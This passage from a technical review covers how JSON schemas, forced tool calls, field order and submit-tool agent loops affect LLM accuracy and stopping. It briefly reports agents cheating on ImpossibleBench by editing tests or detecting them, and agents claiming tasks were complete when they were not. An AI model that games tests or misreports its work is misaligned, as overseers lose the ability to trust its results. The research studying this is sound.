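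Developers can easily leave out fields that nobody will use and check how often responses reach the token limit, since a truncated object looks like a reasoning failure in an accuracy score. These precautions would not have been enough for every model in these studies, because several open models lost accuracy even with two fields and a high token limit.

### Small models and valid wrong answers

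*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) studies models small enough to run on a user's own device. The main experiment tested three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters on 1,000 short synthetic problems. The baseline prompt already included a request for JSON, so the results measure the effect of enforcing the format but not the effect of requesting it.

Enforcing a schema with a single answer field raised valid output from 61.5% to 100% but lowered correct answers from 19.7% to 11.0%. Many of the correct answers given without enforcement were in malformed JSON, so for a program that rejects invalid objects, the share of usable correct answers fell only from 12.0% to 11.0%.

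The more worrying change was that the share of outputs that were valid but wrong rose from 49.5% before enforcement to 88.9% afterwards. A program can detect a malformed object and retry, but it can't detect a wrong answer in a correctly formatted one.

The effect also varied by model. Enforcing the format lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy by 20 points but raised that of SmolLM2-1.7B, which was bad at producing JSON unaided. The accuracy of a larger model, Qwen2.5-3B, fell from 39.0% to 23.7%.

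In a second experiment, Qwen2.5-1.5B turned 200 requests into calendar entries with a date, time, duration, attendee and topic. When the model was asked for JSON but not forced to follow the schema, 91.5% of the entries were correct. Enforcing the schema lowered this to 48.0%. All entries were valid in both cases. All 104 incorrect entries under the enforced schema had the wrong duration, and 102 of them had no other mistake. For example, a 30-minute meeting with Leo became a 180-minute meeting.

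This result is strange because the model was already producing valid entries every time, so a mask that blocks only invalid tokens should have changed almost nothing. The enforced grammar may have been narrower than the validity check, for example in the spacing or field order it accepted, or the software may have handled that one number badly. Ray also found that SmolLM2's accuracy depended on which of two software packages enforced the grammar, which makes a software cause more plausible. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that schemas impair reasoning, but it gives developers good reason to check the content of the fields after they switch enforcement on, because a validity rate of 100% would have hidden this failure.

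### A study that found almost no effect

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, reported the most reassuring result. They tested GPT-4o on eight tasks, including school mathematics, credit decisions and code, and compared free text with JSON, XML and YAML. Every format had the same two parts, reasoning and an answer. They repeated the comparison with several versions of the instructions and combined the results, so that no single wording could determine the result.

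Yuan and colleagues found no detectable effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios. Those 48 scenarios are only 24 comparisons, each judged at both a strict and a looser threshold for statistical significance. At the strict threshold, format had a significant effect in two of the 24. JSON lowered accuracy on shuffled objects from 99.2% to 96.5%, and YAML raised it on last letters from 94.0% to 97.7%. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 24 tests.

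However, failing to detect an effect does not show that there is none. On a set of questions about running computer systems, GPT-4o scored 25% in free text and 33% in JSON, and even that difference was not statistically significant. On three of the other tasks, it scored at least 94% in free text, so those tasks were too easy to reveal much.

Yuan and colleagues' study is compatible with Fan's results because it used only simple schemas, mostly on easier tasks. In Fan's tests of hard mathematics, GPT-4o's accuracy fell 12 points with the long form but did not fall with a simple two-field schema.

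Among their other models, the format affected small models in 7 of 24 scenarios, while OpenAI's o3, which reasons before it answers, was consistently resistant. Schall and de Melo's *The Hidden Cost of Structure* tested 11 models and found that constrained decoding often helped base models, which have learned only to continue text, but often hurt models further trained to follow instructions. Agents generally use instruction-trained models.

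Structured and free-text answers can be equally accurate but differ in variety. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) reports that short answers in 31 categories became less varied when the prompt also requested JSON, XML, YAML, CSV or square brackets. A developer who runs the contract agent twenty times and counts the verdicts may therefore see more agreement in JSON than in prose, even though the evidence for the verdicts is no better.

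### When structure raises accuracy

Among reasoning tasks, logic puzzles showed the clearest gains. In tests by Lee and colleagues, GPT-5.4-nano scored 13.5 points higher when the prompt requested JSON, and Grok 4.1 Fast 4.0 points higher. To rule out a scoring error, the researchers read, for each model, 100 puzzles it had solved only in a structured format. They found that most of the free-text failures were mistakes in reasoning. They think the template helps these models apply the clues more reliably.

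Other gains say more about poor free-text answers than about good templates:

- Olmo3.1-32B answered 16% of the puzzles in free text with a quick guess and no reasoning. A required reasoning field prevented this. Without those guesses in the comparison, most of the gain disappeared.
- Nemotron3-nano tended to start its free-text answers with a table, which it filled in before it had worked through the clues. JSON made it reason first.
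- SmolLM3-3B scored 22.9% on science questions with four options, which is worse than guessing. Restricting it to the permitted letters helped without any improvement in its reasoning.

The same template can raise a model's accuracy in one subject and lower it in another. Fan had Haiku 4.5 answer multiple-choice questions using a template that required an analysis of each option. Its accuracy rose by 15 points in law and fell by 13 in physics. Fan suggests that comparing options suits legal questions, while physics needs a step-by-step derivation. These figures are rough because they come from a single run with 100 questions per subject.

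Structure also has an advantage when the task is to fill in a form. Extracting names and dates from a document takes less reasoning than solving a competition problem, and classification only requires choosing one value from a list. But *Lost in Formatting* (2026) reports that changing only the output format sometimes changed a model's extraction score by more than 40%, and that the best format depended on the model family and the data.

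These results suggest that a short form with a reasoning field before the verdict is unlikely to reduce the contract agent's accuracy much on a recent closed model, at least when no page is missing.

### The strongest models

Claude Opus 4.7 was the most capable model in these accuracy studies. Fan gave it 133 AIME problems, and it scored 96.2% with the short prompt and 91.0% with the long JSON form, a difference of seven problems that chance could explain. On 198 graduate-level science questions, it scored 4.0 points lower with JSON, which chance could also explain. Pooling the two sets gives a statistically significant loss, but Fan decided to pool them after seeing the results. When a third set of 500 much harder mathematics problems is added, on which JSON made no difference, the loss is no longer statistically significant. A small loss of accuracy on difficult questions is plausible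 for Opus 4.7, but this evidence does not establish it.

None of these studies measured how much accuracy structured answers lose in the models developers would now choose for the hardest work, such as Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.2 Astra and the Gemini 4 models. They also leave out the largest open-weight models, since Lee and colleagues tested none above 32 billion parameters. Three of the four closed models in their study were small, low-cost versions, and they found no loss in the newer ones, so a large loss for a frontier model with a simple JSON schema would be surprising.

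Testing this properly will need questions of moderate difficulty, because a format can add few errors when a model solves nearly everything or has few correct answers to lose. Fan expects the largest effect where a model gets 50% to 70% of the questions right, but could not find a public mathematics benchmark in that range even for Opus 4.7, which solved 96% of the AIME problems and 29% of the harder set.

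## Where the reasoning goes when the answer must be a tool call

Most of the templates in the accuracy studies gave the model somewhere to reason, usually a field before the answer. A forced tool call can remove that space. To force a call, Anthropic prefills the response with the opening of a tool call, and the model continues from there. The model therefore can't write an explanation before the call, even if the prompt asks for one.

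Claude Opus 5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 think by default, but Anthropic says they skip thinking when a developer forces a tool call.

Suppose the contract agent has opened every page in the scan and the developer's program now forces the submit tool. If `verdict` is the first argument, the model has to choose between "permitted" and "not permitted" almost immediately. It can still use anything it wrote while reading, because that text is part of its input. But it loses the chance to reason about all the pages together before answering, when it could notice, for example, that page 9 was missing.

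Theory also gives a reason to expect trouble on hard questions. A model does a limited amount of computation for each token, so reasoning tokens give it more steps. Lee and colleagues cite a proof by Banerjee and colleagues that a model restricted to a finite set of answers, with no reasoning first, can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are roughly the problems that a fixed number of parallel steps can solve, however long the input. Copying a date from a page needs no more than that, but following a chain of cross-references between clauses might.

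*Tool choice* (Albert, 2024), an Anthropic tutorial that now uses Haiku 5.5, shows the effect in a few example runs. The model had a calculator and a sentiment tool for reporting how positive or negative a tweet is. When it could choose freely, it used 159 thinking tokens on a tweet about a good meal and 73 on one about adopting cats. When it had to call the sentiment tool, it used none on either tweet and gave the scores directly.

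These runs don't show that the scores got worse, because the model never chose the sentiment tool in the free runs, which leaves no scores to compare. Much of the thinking in those runs was about whether to call a tool at all. In the second forced run, Haiku also called the calculator, because forcing one tool doesn't block the others. When forced to submit, the contract agent could therefore also ask to open another page, and the page would arrive too late to affect the verdict. Developers can prevent this by turning off parallel tool calls.

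### Why newer models reject forced calls

In 2025, Anthropic told developers that its testing had shown that forcing a tool call, which stops the model from reasoning in text first, "should not reduce performance". Developers who wanted to keep the reasoning could leave the choice of tool to the model and name the right tool in the prompt. Anthropic's example was a weather lookup, where the model needs little reasoning to fill in "London". The claim may well be true of such calls, but it is harder to believe for a submit tool whose arguments are the answer to a difficult question.

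Anthropic has since stopped accepting forced tool calls on many of its models. Claude Fable 5 accepted them, but Anthropic's migration guide lists their removal as a breaking change in Fable 5.1, so upgrading can break an agent that relies on forced calls. LiteLLM, whose software passes requests to models from many providers, explains that Fable 5.1 always thinks and that a forced call would skip the thinking.

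The software company Narrative rejects any request to its interface that asks for both thinking and a forced tool call. It says that some models would otherwise stop reasoning and give measurably worse answers, with nothing in the response to show it. On Anthropic's interface, developers can check whether the model reasoned, because each response reports the number of thinking tokens used.

If the model can choose whether to call the submit tool, it may finish in prose instead, and the program then has to ask again or accept the text. A strict schema for the final response avoids this and still allows thinking, but the answer is then no longer a tool call.

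### Forced and optional calls on hard mathematics

Fan's comparison of interfaces gives the clearest evidence that a forced call can lower accuracy. On 100 hard mathematics problems, GPT-4o-mini scored 60% in free text and 10% with a forced call. The median forced response had 328 tokens, so the call's arguments contained more than a bare number. JSON mode used only about 100 more tokens and scored 41 points higher than the forced call, so length probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

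Fan also made the tool optional. GPT-4o-mini then scored 57%, close to its free-text result, but it called the tool for only 8 of the 100 problems, so a program that needed structured answers would have received very few. The larger GPT-4o did better. It both wrote text and called the tool in 70 of 100 responses, and it was about as accurate as in free text.

The table shows accuracy on the same problems. In the two-turn arrangement, the model reasons in one turn and calls the tool in the next.

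| Arrangement | Free reasoning first? | Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | Yes | 87% | 56% | 60% |
| Text followed by a tool call | Yes | 88% | – | – |
| Optional tool call | If the model writes text first | – | 57% | 57% |
| Two turns | Yes | 86% | 51% | 59% |
| Free reasoning, then JSON in the same response | Yes | 84% | 59% | 55% |
| JSON mode | Partly | – | 51% | 51% |
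| Long JSON description | No | 53% | 40% | 34% |
| Forced tool call | No | – | – | 10% |

Every arrangement that let the model reason freely before answering scored within 5 points of free text. The forced-call result comes from one small model released in 2024, so it is a poor guide to how much a current model's score would drop on a contract question. The two-turn result is more useful to someone building an agent, because it suggests that a tool call does little harm if the agent has already written out its reasoning in an earlier turn.

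### Verdict first or reasoning first

Suppose the developer adds a reasoning field to the contract schema but puts it last:

```json
{
  "verdict": "permitted",
  "clause": "9",
  "confidence": 0.7,
  "reasoning": "Clause 4 mentions notice under clause 9, so the contract allows termination by notice."
}
```

The model chose "permitted" before it wrote any of this reasoning. Because the verdict is already in the text it is continuing, the model is likely to defend it. If the reasoning came first, the model might write that page 9 is missing before it reached a verdict. It would still have to choose one of the two allowed values, but the reader would at least learn about the missing page from the reasoning.

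*LLM as a Scorer* (2024) tested how the order of JSON fields affects scores. GPT-4 rated 25 sets of dialogues with known faults, such as repetition or contradictions, ten times each. The average score was 5.34 when the reasons came first and 3.26 when the score came first, although the reasons were similar. Field order can therefore change a judgment considerably, but the test did not establish which order is more accurate. Since every set had faults, it could be the one that produced lower scores.

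Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. With a ten-line prompt telling it to work through the situation, the task, the action and the result, the model answered correctly in all 20 trials. Jo then put the same instruction inside an interview-coaching product's prompt, which was more than 60 lines long and also told the model to "Lead with specifics". The model was right in 0 of 20 trials with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another. One response began "Short answer: Walk" and then correctly worked out that the car had to be at the car wash.

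Jo concludes that the long prompt made the model commit to an answer too early. The group with six correct answers supports this, because seven responses mentioned that the car had to be there but only two of those recommended driving. In the group with no correct answers, however, no response mentioned it, so the model may have missed the point for other reasons. The prompts also differed in length, role and style rules, and the experiment used only one trick question, with thinking off.

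*Order Matters in Hallucination* (2024) found that models can give different answers to the same question depending on whether they state the answer or the reasoning first. It proposes asking for both orders and comparing the results. A developer could use this to find questions on which the agent is unreliable, though it doubles the number of calls.

The advice to put reasoning first has exceptions. *Teach-to-Reason with Scoring* (2025) trained a model to mark essays and found that its predictions were more stable when it gave the score before the rationale. A larger model had written the training rationales to fit scores it already knew, so the trained model may have learned to judge an essay without writing out its reasons. *Thinking Out of Order* (2026) studies diffusion language models, which don't have to generate text strictly from left to right, so an answer that appears first in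 the output may not be what the model decided first.

The order of the fields also matters less when the model thinks first, because the reasoning is already in its input when it writes the verdict. In the study by Lee and colleagues, the amount of thinking depended mainly on the question, not the template, and sentences about the format made up at most 3% of it. The order still matters if a forced call skips the thinking or if the model treats the question as too easy to need it.

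### Adding a reasoning field

The simplest remedy is to put a reasoning field before the answer. Fan found that GPT-4o scored 17% on the hard mathematics problems when the prompt asked for JSON with only an answer field, and 59% when it also asked for a reasoning field first. The other three models gained 1 to 5 points. Nothing enforced the format, so those models may have written their reasoning before the JSON even when the prompt asked for only the answer.

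A reasoning field adds output tokens but needs no second call. With Anthropic's strict schemas, the developer also has to make the field required, because optional fields come last. The main weakness is that the model still has to reason inside the structured object. Several of the open models that Lee and colleagues tested lost accuracy with this arrangement.

### Answering first and formatting second

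Two-pass generation moves the reasoning out of the structured object. In the first call, the developer asks the question without mentioning a format, and the model answers in free text. In the second, the developer gives the model that answer and the schema, and asks it to fill in the fields. The developer can enforce the schema in the second call, when most of the reasoning is done.

Lee and colleagues compared two-pass generation with a single structured response in 72 combinations of open model, task and format. Two passes were significantly better in 42 of them and significantly worse in 2, with an average gain of 6.8 points. They also reduced the loss in writing quality. Qwen3-8B's quality score was 13.7 points lower than in free text when it wrote directly in LaTeX, but only 6.1 points lower when it wrote in free text and then converted the result.

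The second call did more than copy the first answer. Qwen3-8B scored 40.6% on the science questions in free text, but its converted answers scored about 7 points higher on average. The second prompt included the question again, so the model had another chance to solve it. That is useful when the first answer is wrong, but the second call can also change a right answer.

Conversion can also fail badly. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on logic puzzles fell by 36.3 points when it converted its answers to LaTeX using a prompt that only described the grammar. When the prompt gave worked examples instead, accuracy was 4.5 points higher than in free text. The risk is subtler for a contract answer, where the careful free-text version said there was "probably some right to give notice" and a second call that allows only two verdicts could easily turn that into "permitted".

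Two-pass generation needs an extra call and roughly doubles the number of tokens, so the user waits longer. Fan tested a cheaper version that does both steps in one response. The prompt told the model to solve the problem in ordinary language and then put the solution into JSON. Average accuracy over three runs was:

| Model | Free text | Long JSON form | Reasoning first, then JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
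| Haiku 4.5 | 89.0% | 54.3% | 82.0% |
| GPT-4o | 53.0% | 42.0% (one run) | 58.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.6% | 37.4% | 56.7% |

Fan calculates that delaying the formatting recovered 80% of the lost accuracy for Haiku and 87% for GPT-4o-mini. But the delayed version also ended in a shorter JSON form, with three main parts instead of seven, which may explain some of the recovery. In a separate test, Haiku filled in a similarly short form without any free reasoning first and matched its free-text score, so shortening the form may have been enough for Haiku. GPT-4o-mini still scored 12 points below free text in that test, so the delay probably did help it.

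### Letting the model think

Thinking separates reasoning from formatting without a second call. Lee and colleagues found that it significantly improved scores in 43 of 72 comparisons and significantly lowered them in 11. The average gain was 9.2 points, more than for two-pass generation, but some of that gain is unrelated to templates, because thinking raised Qwen3-32B's mathematics score from 84.4% to 93.7% even in free text.

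Some of the losses had little to do with templates. Eight of the 11 losses were on logic puzzles, where thinking also lowered Olmo3-7B's free-text score from 69.3% to 51.7%. The study limited responses to 8,192 tokens, and long thinking may have left too little room for the answer. On mathematics, thinking improved 22 of 24 comparisons and worsened none. Thinking didn't help with writing, where Qwen3-32B lost 6.8 points in LaTeX without thinking and 8.4 points with it.

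Using both remedies isn't always better than using one. Olmo3.1-32B scored about 9 points lower in mathematics when it thought first and then converted its answer in a second call than when it thought first and answered in free text.

Fan tested thinking on a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7. With thinking, its score on 133 competition problems in JSON rose from 91.0% to 94.7%, and the gap to free text narrowed from 5.3 points to 2.3. Neither gap was statistically significant, so this is only weak evidence that thinking removes a loss of accuracy from JSON in the best models.

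Thinking uses output tokens, which developers pay for, and it delays the answer. For models that let developers set a thinking budget, Anthropic's *Extended thinking* recommends starting near 1,024 tokens for simple tasks and at 16,000 or more for complex ones. Thinking also counts towards the limit on the whole response, so a developer who turns it on without raising the limit may get a structured answer that is cut off.

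Newer Claude models don't accept a fixed thinking budget. They use adaptive thinking, where the model adjusts how much it thinks. At lower effort settings, it may skip thinking on inputs that look easy. The contract question could look easy if the agent hasn't detected the missing page. A required reasoning field is a sensible backup in such cases.

More reasoning before a tool call can make the call worse. *Brief Is Better* (2026) studied tasks in which an agent picks one of two to four functions and fills in its arguments. It found that long reasoning could make the model stray from the required format or call functions that don't exist. Strictly enforcing the format can prevent malformed calls, but it can't prevent the model from choosing the wrong function from those available.

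### Turning the grammar on after the reasoning

Developers who run their own models can let the model reason freely and start enforcing the schema partway through the same response. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Constraining*, propose a method called In-Writing that works like this:

1. The model generates text with no mask, and the software checks each new token against a short list of trigger tokens.
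2. When the model generates a trigger token, the software leaves it out of the text and turns on the mask.
3. The model fills in the schema, with all its reasoning still in the input.
4. Generation stops when the object is complete.

The difference from ordinary constrained decoding fits in one formula. Let $x$ be the question, $f$ the required format, $r$ a line of reasoning and $y$ the answer. If the schema applies from the start, the format affects both the reasoning and the answer:

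$$p(y \mid x, f) = \sum_r p(r \mid x, f)\, p(y \mid x, r, f)$$

In-Writing replaces $p(r \mid x, f)$ with $p(r \mid x)$, the probability of the same reasoning with no format imposed. The format then affects only how the model turns its reasoning into an answer.

The choice of trigger strongly affects accuracy. An opening brace, which seems a natural trigger for JSON, can also appear in the middle of a calculation, and the software then cuts off the reasoning and forces an answer. On school mathematics, accuracy was more than 30% lower when a brace could trigger the mask. Triggering it only on the token that marks the end of the response largely solved this, because the model generates that token when it has finished. The structured part then added only 5 to 20 tokens.

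The results for Llama3-8B, averaged over nine versions of the prompt, were:

| Task | Free text | Schema from the start | Two-pass | In-Writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 66.2% | 48.9% | 74.7% | 77.9% |
| Last letters | 41.9% | 28.0% | 70.1% | 70.3% |
| Shuffled objects | 1.0% | 15.7% | 27.0% | 39.2% |

The reasoning was identical in the free-text, two-pass and In-Writing columns, so the scores differ only because of how each method extracted the final answer. Free text did badly because the scoring program looked for a set phrase such as "answer is:", which the model often left out. In-Writing's advantage over free text is therefore not evidence of better reasoning. Its advantage over imposing a schema from the start is more relevant, but it varied by model. On school mathematics, it was 29 points for Llama3-8B and less than 3 for Gemma2-9B.

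Nguyen and colleagues also found extraction errors in two-pass generation, even when a larger model, Qwen3-32B, did the converting. Two-pass generation did especially badly on a medical task with 49 possible diagnoses. In-Writing avoids having a second model read the whole first answer, but it requires control over the decoding software. The closest equivalent on a hosted service is thinking combined with a strict schema, where the grammar also applies only after the reasoning.

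CRANE, an earlier method by Banerjee and colleagues, switches the grammar on and off several times in one response, so the model reasons in ordinary text and the grammar applies only between special delimiters, for example around a formula. This keeps the formulas readable by a program, but the grammar can leave out something the model needs. On math problems with symbols in place of numbers, CRANE's grammar didn't allow the rounding function that some solutions required. Nguyen and colleagues report gains of up to 32% over CRANE, but the marking may not have been equally strict. They marked their own answers by hand because some reference solutions were wrong, and took several comparison scores from the CRANE paper.

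Draft-conditioned constrained decoding, a 2026 method by Reddy and colleagues, is closer to two-pass generation. According to Lee and colleagues, the model first writes a free-text draft. It then generates the final answer with the draft in its input, while the software enforces the grammar.

### Replacing tool calls with text

A more radical option is to drop the structured call. In *Natural Language Tools*, Johnson, Pain and West (2025) had models choose tools in plain text. They prompted the model to think about which tools were relevant and then list every tool with YES or NO beside it. A simple program read the list and ran the chosen tools, and a separate step produced the reply to the user.

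They compared this with each model's built-in tool calls in 6,400 trials on ten models, using 32 invented messages to a customer service agent and a mental health support agent. A trial counted as correct only if the model chose exactly the right set of tools. Accuracy rose from 69.1% with structured calls to 87.5% with text, and every model improved. GPT-5 went from 85.9% to 92.2%. Nearly half of the average gain came from Kimi K2, which rose from 40% to 90%, and Llama 4 Scout, which rose from 38% to 72%. The other eight models gained about 12 points on average.

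The text version used 31% fewer tokens in total because it left out the JSON descriptions of the tools. But it generated 38% more output, since the model had to list every tool each time. It also needed a separate step for every reply, even when no tool was relevant.

In the text version, the model had to think first, consider every tool, and choose tools separately from writing its reply. Any of these could have helped, so the experiment doesn't show that JSON caused the errors. The text version's list of YES and NO answers is also an answer template that comes after the reasoning. A fairer comparison would give the structured version the same instructions and a reasoning field.

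Johnson and colleagues tested only tool choice in a single turn, using tools that took no arguments. They left out forced calls because not every model supported them. A submit tool poses almost the opposite problem, because the agent has only one tool to choose and the whole answer goes in that tool's arguments.

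## How a submit tool changes when an agent stops

An agent can reason well and still answer too early or too late. When it can finish only by calling a submit tool, the rules of its loop affect when it answers and whether it answers at all.

### The loop in Inspect

In Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, the general-purpose agent `react` follows the usual agent loop, with `submit()` among its tools. Two kinds of response get special treatment:

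- If the model writes a message without a tool call, the program adds a continuation message and runs the model again.
- If the model calls `submit()`, the run ends and Inspect scores the answer. If the developer allows several attempts, Inspect scores each submission straight away and lets the model try again after a wrong one.

The default continuation message begins "Please proceed to the next step using your best judgement" and tells the model to call `submit()` if it believes it has finished.

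UK AISI gives two reasons for using a submit tool. First, models sometimes say they will call a tool and then don't, and a loop that stopped at the first message without a tool call would end those runs too early. Second, an explicit submission makes it possible to score an answer and allow another attempt. If a developer disables the submit tool, the run ends by default as soon as the model stops calling tools.

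*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a run that a continuation message might have saved. On a research task with several stages, an agent using Qwen3.7-max wrote a hypothesis, said it was "Ready for your next instruction" and ended its turn after about 65 seconds. It had written no experiment code and scored zero.

Ending a run over a formatting error can also do harm. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) describes a configuration that required agents to include a progress marker in their messages. The program ended 22.7% of runs because a marker was missing, and only 1.6% because an agent claimed too early that it had finished.

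Runs can also end without a submission. Inspect can end a task and send it to scoring when the agent exceeds a limit the developer set, according to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.agent*. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of 95 failed runs by multi-agent systems, found that the surrounding program, not an agent, ended nearly half of the runs in one part of a benchmark.

### A correct answer that the loop rejects

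Suppose the contract agent runs in this loop. It reads the scan, finds that page 9 is missing and writes a message explaining the problem and asking for the page. The message contains no tool call, so the program tells the agent to proceed using its best judgement.

The agent can now reread pages it has already seen or call `submit()`. If the submit tool requires one of the two verdicts, any submission will be a guess. The default system prompt adds to the pressure to submit by describing the model as "attempting to submit the best possible answer".

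UK AISI describes a missing tool call as "typically an oversight". That is probably true of most messages without a tool call, but here the message was the right response. The loop handles both cases the same way because it checks only for a tool call.

This follows from the design, but researchers do not seem to have measured how often models guess after a continuation message. A simple test would be to give an agent the same incomplete documents with and without the submit tool and count the verdicts it returns in each case.

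Developers can avoid the problem without disabling the tool. Inspect lets them replace the continuation message or write a function that controls whether the loop continues. That function could end the run when the contract agent writes that evidence is missing.

### Repeated attempts

Allowing more attempts raises an agent's score even if the agent is no better at the task. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

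$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability $p = 0.4$, the chance of at least one success is 40% with one attempt and $1 - 0.6^3$, or 78%, with three. Results from a benchmark that allows three scored attempts are therefore not comparable with results from one that allows a single attempt.

Real attempts are rarely independent, because the model's context includes its earlier answer and the fact that it was wrong. This can make scores misleading. The contract schema, for example, has only two verdicts, so an agent whose first verdict was marked wrong can submit the other one. If the scorer checks only the verdict, the agent will always succeed within two attempts, even if it never opens a page. In ordinary use there is no answer key, so the company would receive the first guess.

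Feedback on failed attempts can also encourage cheating. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave models coding tasks whose tests contradicted the written instructions, so an agent could pass only by breaking the instructions, for example by editing the tests or writing code that recognised them. Allowing up to ten submissions with feedback raised the average cheating rate on one set of tasks from 33% to 38%, and the pass rate on the original, solvable tasks from 80% to 83%.

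### Stopping too early

Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights*, define "premature termination" as stopping before the task is complete and "termination miss" as continuing after it is complete. They built a tool to diagnose these and other failures and tested it partly on runs with faults they had inserted. Those runs can't show how often agents make either error on their own.

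In *Long-Horizon Scaling*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured early stopping in 665 runs from AutoLab, a set of research-engineering tasks with time budgets of 2 to 12 hours. The runs used seven models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The agent ended 65.6% of the runs itself, after a median of 32% of the available time. In 86.7% of those cases, it claimed in its last message that the work was complete.

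To estimate how much more the agents could have scored by continuing, the researchers compared each stopped run with runs of the same model on the same task that had similar scores at that point but were still working. The runs that continued gained another 4.8 points out of 100 on average by the deadline. On FrontierSWE, a software-engineering benchmark, the average gain was 7.2 points, although its records do not show why runs ended.

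AutoLab agents can submit work repeatedly without ending the run, but they tended to stop soon after a submission. The last submission before a stop was the run's best so far only 26% of the time, compared with 47% for earlier submissions in the same runs, so reaching a new best does not explain why the agents stopped. When a submit tool ends the run, agents cannot submit a draft and continue working.

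Some programs use a stop hook, which blocks an agent's attempt to stop and tells it to keep working. In *Infrathon* (2026), Zheng and colleagues report that a stop hook raised scores by 7% to 25% in three selected runs on AI infrastructure tasks, but three selected runs can't show the average effect. They also used recorded runs to simulate starting afresh whenever an agent quit. In the simulation, keeping the best result raised the AutoLab score by 4.4 points, while keeping the last result lowered it by 7.7.

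Whether a program lets an agent stop can also change how models compare. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 stopped earliest on AutoLab. They ranked sixth and seventh of the seven models by gain per hour of available time, but first and second by gain per hour worked. Zheng and colleagues recommend that benchmarks report both figures and state whether agents may stop early.

More time does not help every unfinished run. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that act on behalf of patients, most incomplete runs ended because the agent stopped. Only 3% of the early finishes contained no action, so agents usually started the work. They often reported that a case was complete when it was not, and they failed to finish mainly because they could not find the right route through the case.

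An agent can also settle on an interpretation long before it submits. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, ran Llama-3.1-70B ten times on each of 100 questions that required searching for evidence. They compared the model's internal activity at the fourth step across runs. On questions where this activity was more similar, the runs also tended to vary less in length, with a correlation of −0.35.

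Much of this correlation arose because the runs had retrieved the same evidence. The measure also did not distinguish questions the model usually got right from those it consistently got wrong. It can therefore be used to detect that an agent has settled, but not whether it did so too soon. Telling the agent to commit to a strategy did not improve accuracy, which was 90.8% with the instruction and 92.3% without it.

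### Continuing after the answer is ready

Coding agents often make the opposite mistake. In *Done, But Still Working*, Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) recorded about 6,000 runs of eight open models fixing software bugs and scored the intermediate versions of each fix with tests hidden from the agents.

In a simple agent program called mini-SWE-agent, the main model, Qwen3.6-27B, ran an average of 18 more commands after its own tests first passed. Those commands accounted for 42% of the cost of these runs, and in 80% to 87% of the runs the agent submitted the fix it already had. In another agent program, SWE-agent, 66% of the same model's cost came after its tests first passed, so the surrounding program seems to affect how long a model continues.

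When asked after its first passing test whether it wanted to submit, the agent agreed in only 6% to 7% of 439 cases. In most of the cases where it continued, the fix already passed the hidden tests.

It worked better to use a fixed rule and stop the agent once its tests had passed twice on the same fix. In a set of new runs, this rule cut costs by 22.8% and lowered the share of solved tasks by 1.0 percentage point, though the study could not rule out a loss of more than 2 points. Stopping early slightly improved DeepSeek-V4-Flash's results because the model's later changes broke more fixes than they repaired.

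The difference between AutoLab and bug fixing probably has a lot to do with the tasks. AutoLab agents can keep raising their score, while a bug-fixing agent can't improve its test results once every test passes. The models differed too, and Yang and colleagues turned thinking off where they could. A passing test was only moderate evidence of success, since the hidden tests failed in about 30% of runs where the agent's own tests had passed.

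### Checking the evidence before accepting an answer

A program can check whether the evidence supports a submission before letting the run end. In *When May an Agent Stop?*, Liu (2026) requires the agent to list its claims and cite the tool result behind each one. A program then checks that the result exists, concerns the right subject and date, and leads to the claimed value. If any check fails, the agent has to continue.

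Liu tested this on 22 synthetic tasks, running each three times from a point where the evidence was incomplete. The agent never stopped without enough support in these 66 runs, but it did so in 40 of 66 under an existing control program. Across these runs and 66 others that started with complete evidence, it finished with a supported answer in 97 of 132, compared with 92 under the control program. The check added about 0.9 decision turns and a quarter of a cent per run.

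For the contract agent, such a check could require the verdict to cite a page containing clause 9. The program would reject both "permitted" and "not permitted". But rejecting them wouldn't give the agent page 9, so the agent would keep failing the check until it reached a limit or found another allowed way to finish. Liu also had to specify in advance what evidence each answer needed, which is much easier for synthetic lookups than for an unfamiliar contract.

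### Deadlines and forced answers

H Company's *Force an answer* documents a command for when a person or program needs an answer before the agent is ready. The command makes the agent stop exploring and answer on its next step, using what it has gathered. If the agent has delegated work to other agents, they get a short time to finish. The system cancels any that are too slow and adds their partial results to the answer.

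A developer can also send this command before a waiting agent has started. The program holds the command until the agent starts, so the agent might have to answer before it has looked at anything. The same can happen when a developer forces a tool call in the agent's first response.

The alternative is a hard deadline with a fallback, which is a preset action the program takes if the answer is late. Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026), in *Late but Valuable*, studied this with simulated laboratory decisions, where the program rejected the sample if the answer was late. An answer was useful only if it arrived in time and was better than rejecting the sample.

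They show that average quality and average speed can together give a false picture. Suppose that answers improve on the fallback by 0.2 on average and half arrive in time. Multiplying the two suggests a benefit of 0.1 per decision. But if on-time answers gain 0.05 and late ones gain 0.35, the actual benefit is only $0.5 \times 0.05 = 0.025$. If every answer is valid, the overestimate is

$$t(1-t)(v_{\text{late}} - v_{\text{on}})$$

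Here $t$ is the share of answers that arrive in time, and $v_{\text{late}}$ and $v_{\text{on}}$ are the average gains of late and on-time answers. In the example, the overestimate is 0.075.

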